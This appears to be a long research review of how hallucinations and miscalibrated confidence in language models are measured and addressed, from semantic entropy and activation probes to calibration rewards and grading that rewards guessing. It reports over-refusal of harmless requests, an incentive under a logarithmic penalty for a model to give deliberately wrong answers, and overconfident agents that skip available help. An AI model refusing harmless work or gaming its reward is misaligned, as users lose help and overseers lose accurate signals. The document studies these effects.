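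They also adapted the method to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. If the new answers disagreed with the claim or with one another, the claim got a high score. These scores detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

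This was good evidence for the third premise, that some score separates right answers from wrong ones. The 0.790 figure was calculated over all wrong answers, including consistent errors that the method was not meant to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a major category of error, because the trained classifier did worse even though it could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That inference now looks weaker, because later classifiers of the same general type have done much better.

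### Newer methods and activation probes

Newer scores based on agreement between samples have brought only modest gains. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods and found that Deg and EigV did best overall. Both measure how similar each pair of samples is instead of sorting the samples into groups. But when the small open model Qwen3-1.7B answered trivia questions, Deg, EigV and semantic entropy all had an AUROC of 0.70.

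The type of task mattered more. When the same model had to answer school mathematics problems without writing out its working, the AUROCs of 16 methods ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, with semantic entropy at 0.46. These results give no sign that any of the scores worked. However, the other reported figures imply that the model got roughly 90% or more of the problems wrong, so each AUROC depends on very few right answers.

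An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers passed between its layers, and estimates whether the answer is wrong. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already graded, and it then needs only one answer instead of ten. Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use hidden states. The model computes its token probabilities from them, and the spread of meanings depends on those probabilities, so the spread can lose information that the hidden states contain. On the mathematics question where their small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, the hidden state still showed signs of uncertainty.

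Probes have a clear advantage on long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compared several methods on text from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The table shows the share of hallucinations each method detected with its threshold set to flag 10% of the correct material.

| Method | AUROC | Hallucinations detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 29% |
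| Token entropy | 0.74 | 37% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe trained together with small changes to the model | 0.93 | 78% |

Even the best of these would produce many false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose a text contains 1,000 names and other details, of which 50 are invented. Semantic entropy and the best probe would each flag 95 of the 950 correct ones. Semantic entropy would also flag about 14 of the 50 invented ones, and the probe about 39. So only 13% of the details that semantic entropy flagged would be invented, and 29% of those that the probe flagged.

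The main drawback of probes is that they need graded examples and may fail on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Farquhar and colleagues saw their classifier deteriorate on such questions. Semantic entropy probes, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kossen and colleagues, are meant to estimate semantic entropy with less computation than repeated sampling. But such an estimate still can't detect errors that have low semantic entropy.

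### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy does not flag a wrong answer if every sample repeats it. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The share of hallucinations whose outputs all agreed in meaning must be at least as high, since outputs can mean the same thing in different words.

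Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors directly. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all meant the same as the model's greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They measured how well different scores separated each type of error from right answers, using four models and two sets of trivia and science questions. The ranges below cover all eight combinations of model and question set.

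| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails here partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors on which the samples agreed. We should even expect an AUROC below 0.5, because the samples sometimes disagree on questions the model gets right, so those answers look less certain than the repeated errors. The results for token probability and the probes are more informative, because these scores also got worse even though they don't depend on agreement between samples.

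The effect on overall performance depends on how common repeated errors are. A randomly picked wrong answer is self-consistent with probability s, so the AUROC over all errors is roughly

AUROC = (1 − s) × AUROC(inconsistent) + s × AUROC(self-consistent)

For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. The overall AUROC would be 0.87 if 12% of errors were self-consistent and 0.72 if half were.

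That share may rise as models improve. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, the remaining errors of stronger models will be fewer but harder to detect by sampling.

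A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. When the second model was a much larger one from the same family, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's probe. This is closer to having a better-informed model check the answer than to measuring the first model's uncertainty.

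### Wrong despite knowing the answer

The link Kang and colleagues draw between hallucination and uncertainty depends on missing knowledge, but models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. When they asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as one in the style of a child who wanted help with a school project, the models got some of them wrong.

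They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and found that 10% to 40% of these errors were above the threshold for high certainty. A follow-up with more prompts, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reported a range of 9% to 43%. These are percentages of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, not of all hallucinations.

"High certainty" is also a generous description in some cases. The researchers chose each threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible, and any imperfect score will leave some errors on the wrong side. For one base model, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5 for the first token of the answer. However, the errors above the threshold were not just noise. In *HACK*, the high-certainty errors of the base model Mistral on one set of questions overlapped by 41% between different introductions, compared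 with 14% for randomly chosen errors. (These figures use token probability as the measure of certainty.)

If a model answers a question correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly after an introduction, sampling answers to both versions of the prompt would show more disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the question as an extension of their method. This should expose some of these errors, but not falsehoods that the model repeats however the question is worded.

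### Recall without truth

Some wrong answers come from the same internal process as right ones, according to Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model correctly complete a sentence about where he studied, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". (He was born in Honolulu.)

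The study tested two open models on 12,293 incomplete factual statements. To find errors like the Obama example, it blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, the error was classed as an associated hallucination. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated hallucinations.

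For this model, existing detection methods had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated hallucinations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. When trained to decline questions, the model learned to decline 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. Their selection method favours this conclusion, since it picks out errors that depend on the subject's name about as much as right answers do. But when they disturbed other parts of the calculation, which they had not used for the selection, the associated hallucinations again behaved like right answers. However, the probes in Tan and colleagues' experiments still had AUROCs of at least 0.75 on self-consistent errors,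 so some repeated errors can be detected from the hidden states.

The mix of the two types of error depends on how well known the subject is. For the people and things with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama-3-8B's responses were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%. Detection therefore works best on obscure subjects, where the singleton theorem also predicts the most hallucination. Users who mostly ask about well-known subjects will get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be hard to detect.

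### Several right answers and vague questions

Samples can also disagree even when every answer is correct. If a user asks for an example of a desert animal and a model names five different desert animals equally often, the semantic entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, well above the 1.3 bits in the sotorasib example.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and the third was too vague to answer without clarification. The study used these sets to compare 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. Its main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the answers scored as most uncertain works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it removes all the wrong answers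 first.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density, a related method | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

On average over the five models, all 16 methods did worse when there were several right answers or when the test included vague questions. But four of the methods on one model and seven on another did slightly better with several right answers than with one. Performance also fell in a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

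One reason for the decline is that a question can have several right answers. The model divides its probability among them, which raises the uncertainty scores of correct responses. With N equally likely right answers, each gets a probability of only 1/N, so it looks like a guess.

Vague questions received lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers, even though different samples could have interpreted the question differently. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to settle on the same interpretation across samples, so their answers agreed.

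The result shows that low uncertainty doesn't mean a model has understood what the user meant. To judge that, developers need a way to detect ambiguity in the question itself. The test counted any answer to a vague question as wrong, even if it was true under one interpretation, so the result doesn't mean that the methods missed many falsehoods.

### When disagreement signals an error

| Case | Do the samples disagree? | Why |
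| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday | Usually | Nothing in the training data favours one answer, so the guesses vary. |
| Learned misconception | Usually not | The training text makes the same wrong answer likely every time. |
| Ambiguous question | Often not | The model tends to settle on one interpretation. |
| Several right answers | Yes, but without an error | The model divides its probability among them. |
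| Reasoning slip | Sometimes | A chance slip varies between samples, but a faulty method gives the same wrong result. |
| Document contradicted | It depends | The samples disagree only if the model sometimes follows the document and sometimes does not. |

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Semantic entropy worked reasonably well across a group of question sets that included simple arithmetic, but it failed on the harder problems that Ou and colleagues gave to a small model. A model that wrote out its working would give a probe or a sampling method more to use, but it would also have more chances to make an early mistake and carry it through to the end.

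The last row of the table is a prediction. Kang and colleagues describe hallucinations in which a model relies on its training and disregards the document it was given. Suppose a company has moved its headquarters from Leeds to York, and a user supplies a document that gives the new address. If the old address is much more common in the training text, the model might answer "Leeds" in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the relevant passages from the model, so their results can't show how often this happens. Since the document is available here, comparing the answer with it would make more sense than measuring uncertainty.

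### A narrower third premise

If a question has only one right answer and the model's sampled answers disagree, some of them must be wrong, so a high uncertainty score is a good reason to look the answer up. A low score is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model may repeat the same error across samples. Developers can find out how often this happens on a given kind of question only by grading answers. Activation probes can detect some of these repeated errors, but they also need graded answers for training, and they do poorly when a false association produces the error.

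The evidence therefore indicates that, on short factual questions with one right answer, uncertainty scores can separate right answers from errors a model makes inconsistently, but are much less reliable for errors it repeats.

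## Miscalibration: confidence that does not match accuracy

A model can be wrong often and still be well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. On average, its guesses had a 54% chance of being that close, and its stated confidence was also 54%. But o3 was miscalibrated on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it was right 98% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 83%.

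A single answer can be a hallucination, but miscalibration shows up only over many answers. One wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model gets one in ten of those wrong. A developer could fix o3's calibration on SciQ by raising its stated confidence, without changing any answers, but adjusting its confidence would not make its guesses about lifespans more accurate.

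### Stated confidence on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, though they list a few departures from it. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025: five reasoning models, which are trained during post-training to work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. Across all the questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

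The table shows averages over the 11 models, calculated from the study's results for each model.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
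| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college admission test | 94% | 82% |

The models were overconfident on four sets and underconfident on two. With every set weighted equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%, so the overall figures depend on the mix of questions as well as on the models.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Four models solved more than 95% of the LSAT puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o solved 36% with an average confidence of 86%. These figures come from just 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form.

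### The hard-easy effect

In most tests, harder questions also differ in other ways, which makes the effect of difficulty hard to isolate. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid this problem. The model receives a person's sex and current age, then guesses their age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within the given margin.

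When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have documented the same pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones in people since the 1970s, and call it the hard-easy effect.

Between those two versions of the task, accuracy rose by 82.4 points but confidence rose by only 46.3, or 0.56 of a point for each point of accuracy. If confidence rose linearly with accuracy, the two would be equal at about 66%. A tester could therefore make the same models look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier versions. The crossing point varies by task, though, since the models were overconfident on BoolQ while getting 82% right.

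Michael and colleagues explain the effect as regression to the mean. Difficulty changes accuracy directly, but it changes confidence only to the extent that the model detects it. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. Questions with very low or very high accuracy should therefore have confidence closer to the average. Some psychologists suggest that overconfidence in people comes from a wish to look competent, but regression to the mean doesn't require such a wish.

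Random error in the stated numbers would not be enough to produce the effect, because errors that were too high as often as too low would cancel out at each level of difficulty. Something has to pull confidence towards a middle value, such as a tendency to give the same number when the question gives little information. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, came close to giving the same number throughout. Its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one point for each extra point of difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The average increase was 0.73 points for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

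Regression to the mean also doesn't explain why average confidence is too high. Michael and colleagues suggest that the test questions were hard enough to produce overconfidence, and that models can lack relevant information without any sign that it is missing.

Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for chat models. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Memorization may explain some of this advantage, because several reasoning models appeared to recall the life tables. The two groups had nearly the same average ECE on SciQ, but on the LSAT puzzles it was 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.40 for chat models. Even on the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, was right 45% of the time with 71% confidence. The reasoning models that did well on the puzzles were confident and nearly always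 right, so their low ECE does not show that their confidence would drop if their accuracy did.

### What post-training does to confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probability GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The post-training included reinforcement learning.

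That is a tenfold increase, but 0.074 is still fairly low, and the graphs cover only one model on one kind of test. Hu and colleagues surveyed the reports released with major models after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Most of the detailed evidence on the causes comes from researchers who train small open models themselves.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose on many questions a model has one candidate answer that is right 60% of the time and another that is right 40%. If it samples them in those proportions, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the better candidate, its average reward is 0.6. Training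 therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 1, although the answer is right only 60% of the time.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a binary reward. During training, its average confidence on competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of ECE that counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though training improved the model's accuracy.

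The effect on verbalized confidence is less straightforward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always find the answer. They then tested the trained models on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

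| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with a calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the binary reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already much too high. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, the trained model's ECE equals its error rate (37% and 46%), as it would if the model always stated 100% confidence. An AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this.

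Hu and colleagues write that base models often have great calibration and "we just need to stop destroying it". That is a fair summary of GPT-4's token probabilities and of the sampled answers that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, but not of Qwen2.5-7B's verbalized confidence, which was badly calibrated before any reinforcement learning. Developers may have to create good calibration for this kind of confidence rather than preserve it.

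### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative reward subtracts a penalty for miscalibration:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1.

If a model states probability q for an answer whose true probability of being right is p, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours accuracy as well as calibration.

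Not every penalty for miscalibration has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

The calibration term reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, because telling the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model trained with the calibration term still had an ECE of 0.21 on the other sets, so its confidence there would be a poor basis for deciding which answers to check. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, the calibration term lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. A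 separate classifier, trained to predict which answers were wrong, had the same ECE and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. They attribute it to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers tend to be right, a small update that raises accuracy also raises confidence, while a small update that improves calibration lowers confidence. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which identifies the best final result but does not guarantee that training will reach it easily.

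Their solution is to reward the reasoning tokens for correctness and the stated-confidence tokens for calibration, so that neither signal affects the other part of the response. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of the binary reward. Its average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for Qwen3-8B before training.

But a lower ECE does not guarantee better discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, which was designed to remove miscalibration. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The hard-easy effect also persisted after training. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

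Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence values that models state before training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can score only what a model generates, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 0.3 gets almost no training on when to use it. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for any confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model produces it.

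They therefore add a stage of training on example responses with a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2. They use equal numbers of responses for each target value. Adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

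The failure to improve AUROC may not generalize, because the same reward raised it from 0.54 to 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' experiment with a different model and task.

### Newer models

Four studies from 2026 cover more recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only people who had been at a particular place could answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* measured models' confidence when filling gaps in proofs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu) used 3,000 questions about invented things, recent events, obscure facts and documents with the answer blacked out. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* audited models that answer questions as agents.

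| Model | Test | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished multiple-choice questions | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unpublished multiple-choice questions | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Unpublished multiple-choice questions | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gaps in proofs | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Gaps in proofs | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gaps in proofs | 0.13 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Invented, recent, obscure or missing facts | 0.14 |
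| GPT-5.4-mini | Invented, recent, obscure or missing facts | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Invented, recent, obscure or missing facts | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Invented, recent, obscure or missing facts | 0.74 |

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same test. The test by Şenol and colleagues is especially severe because the researchers switched reasoning off and half of the questions have no answer that the model could get right. Any confidence in an unqualified answer to those questions counts as overconfidence.

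Calibration varies widely between models, even within a single test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has four times the ECE of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model of the same generation. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench. Language models can therefore no longer be described as overconfident in general, although many still are.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident. When the relevant evidence was easy to find, 123 of its answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. When the evidence was buried, 118 of 123 answers still had a stated confidence of 90% or more, and about 22 of those were wrong. Four of the five answers with lower confidence were wrong, so lower confidence was a good warning sign, but it identified only 4 of about 26 errors.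 Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clear evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

### Does confidence follow competence or cues?

A model's words about confidence matter even when nobody reads them if they affect its behaviour. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether they do by inserting one sentence at the end of a model's reasoning, just before it chose between answering a question and calling a tool for help. The sentence was either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and everything before it was identical.

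All nine open models tested called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, on both sets of questions. The median difference across the 18 combinations was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

The sentence mostly changed decisions on the wrong questions. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong without help, or to answering without the tool on a question it had got right. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points better than changing decisions at random.

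The inserted sentence contained no information about the question, which makes this result less surprising. It could have helped the model choose which questions to use the tool on only if the model had combined it with other signs of difficulty. Such signs did have some influence, since with no sentence inserted, the models called the tool more often on questions they had failed than on those they had got right, by a median of 5.6 points. The inserted sentence shifted tool use nearly four times as much as the model's actual ability did.

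The experiment measured tool use rather than stated confidence, and the researchers wrote the confidence statements. It shows that a model can act on such a statement whether or not it is accurate, so a badly calibrated statement could lead to a bad decision about when to get help. It doesn't show that the confidence statements models generate themselves are arbitrary.

### Overconfidence in agents

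An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. An overconfident agent can ruin the whole task by failing to get help when it needs it.

Saxena and Upadhyay offered models a free expert and told them that it would return a correct answer with its working. On MuSiQue, where each question requires two linked facts, models still answered between 64% and 96% of the questions themselves. Without help, the nine open models had got between 51% and 83% right. If the model that answered 96% itself got no more than 83% right, at least 13% of its answers were errors that it could have avoided by asking the expert. The decision not to ask came before the final answer, and nothing later in the task could correct it.

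The gap between confidence and accuracy can grow over longer tasks. Suppose an agent has to get ten independent steps right, and it is 98% confident in each but right 82% of the time, roughly like GPT-5.6 Sol on the audited questions. Its stated confidence would imply an 82% chance of completing the task (0.98¹⁰), but the true chance would be 14% (0.82¹⁰). This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. Hu and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to define calibration for the intermediate decisions in a task and for the task as a whole.

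### Are other failures forms of miscalibration?

Hu and colleagues argue for a much broader idea of miscalibration. In their view, it includes hallucination, homogenized output (answers that are too alike) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). They distinguish four facets:

| Facet | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic | Sampled outputs do not follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. | Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. |
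| Semantic | Confidence does not match correctness. | A model confidently gives the wrong number of Rs in "strawberry". |
| Distributional | Outputs cover too little of the range of valid responses. | Stories set in non-Western countries keep returning to the same clichés. |
| Metacognitive | The model misjudges its own competence or the value of an action. | A model spends almost 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3, or refuses a harmless request that contains the word "kill". |

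Their argument has four steps:

1. Each of these failures is a mismatch between something the model produces and a target it should match.
2. Any mismatch of this kind is miscalibration.
3. Repairs aimed at one failure leave the underlying mismatch in place, and greater capability does not remove it.
4. Developers should therefore make calibration a primary goal of evaluation and training.

Not every such mismatch should be called miscalibration. We can test a stated confidence of 80% by checking whether about 80% of the answers given with that confidence are right. This test doesn't work for stories, because a story isn't right or wrong. A model that wrote the same story every time could predict its own output with 100% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. To call that model miscalibrated, we first have to choose a target distribution, such as the range of published fiction or the range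 of stories that users would enjoy. Hu and colleagues accept that the target distribution has to be estimated, but people can disagree about which distribution to estimate, and calibration can't settle that.

Over-refusal can also occur when the model's probability estimate is correct. Suppose 2% of requests of a certain kind lead to harm, and the model estimates the risk at exactly 2%. If its developers want it to refuse anything above 1%, it will refuse 98 harmless requests for every two harmful ones. The estimate is perfectly calibrated, and the refusals users complain about come from the threshold. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction in a medical example, where a model has low confidence in a diagnosis but gives it anyway because its policy favours answering.

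Failures that fit the same description can still have different causes. Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal" and don't claim that one solution would fix everything. Yet they call targeted repairs "patches, not cures" and say that progress requires "targeting this root". If the framework only describes the failures, it gives no reason to expect a common root. A model may invent a birthday because it lacks the fact, while training on human preferences can make its stories more alike. Looking up the birthday would fix the first problem but not the second, and it would still be worth doing.

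Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better calibrated. Hu and colleagues cite research that found larger models no better calibrated, across a range of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model in each generation did better on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. But that score also depends on accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate answers rather than better calibration.

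Developers can measure whether confidence matches correctness and whether agents ask for help at the right time. Hu and colleagues make a good case for publishing those results, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the broad definition.

Even this broad definition does not cover all the failures that researchers cite in support of uncertainty quantification. Data contamination is not among the four facets because it is a fault in a test, not in the model's estimates. Unfaithful explanations don't have their own facet. Hu and colleagues briefly mention them as a failure of self-assessment, but a model could have exactly the right confidence in an answer and still misreport how it reached that answer.

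### Can users tell which answers are wrong?

The second premise in the case for uncertainty quantification is that a model's output does not show which answers are wrong. This premise would be false if a model reliably stated lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, because verbalized confidence is part of the output.

Models differ in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence values, and its answers were right more often at higher values. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers had nearly the same stated confidence as its right ones. If a model always states 100%, its confidence cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

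A high expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence that language models need uncertainty quantification, since rescaling the confidence scores can correct it. Supporting that claim requires evidence of poor discrimination, meaning that the scores don't reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Many studies of miscalibration don't report discrimination.

A user who sees a stated confidence of 98% cannot tell whether it comes from a model that is right 98% of the time or one that is right 82% of the time. Researchers can check this against graded answers, but a user would need test results for that model on similar questions.

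## Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer earns the same as "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even for a guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

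Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some response must be right, so at least one has a chance of scoring, and an abstention has none. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that search the web. When a search doesn't settle the question, guessing still has the higher expected score.

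This kind of grading also doesn't reward identifying doubtful answers, because the best policy is to give them anyway.

### Two models that know the same amount

Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 5 more right and 45 wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
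| Abstainer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Guesser | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 10 |

The guesser ranks first on accuracy but last by a wide margin when each error subtracts a full point. A much smaller penalty would also reverse the ranking. The guesser gains 5 points and makes 45 errors, so any penalty above one ninth of a point per error puts the abstainer ahead.

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models that come close to this example. They use SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

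| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

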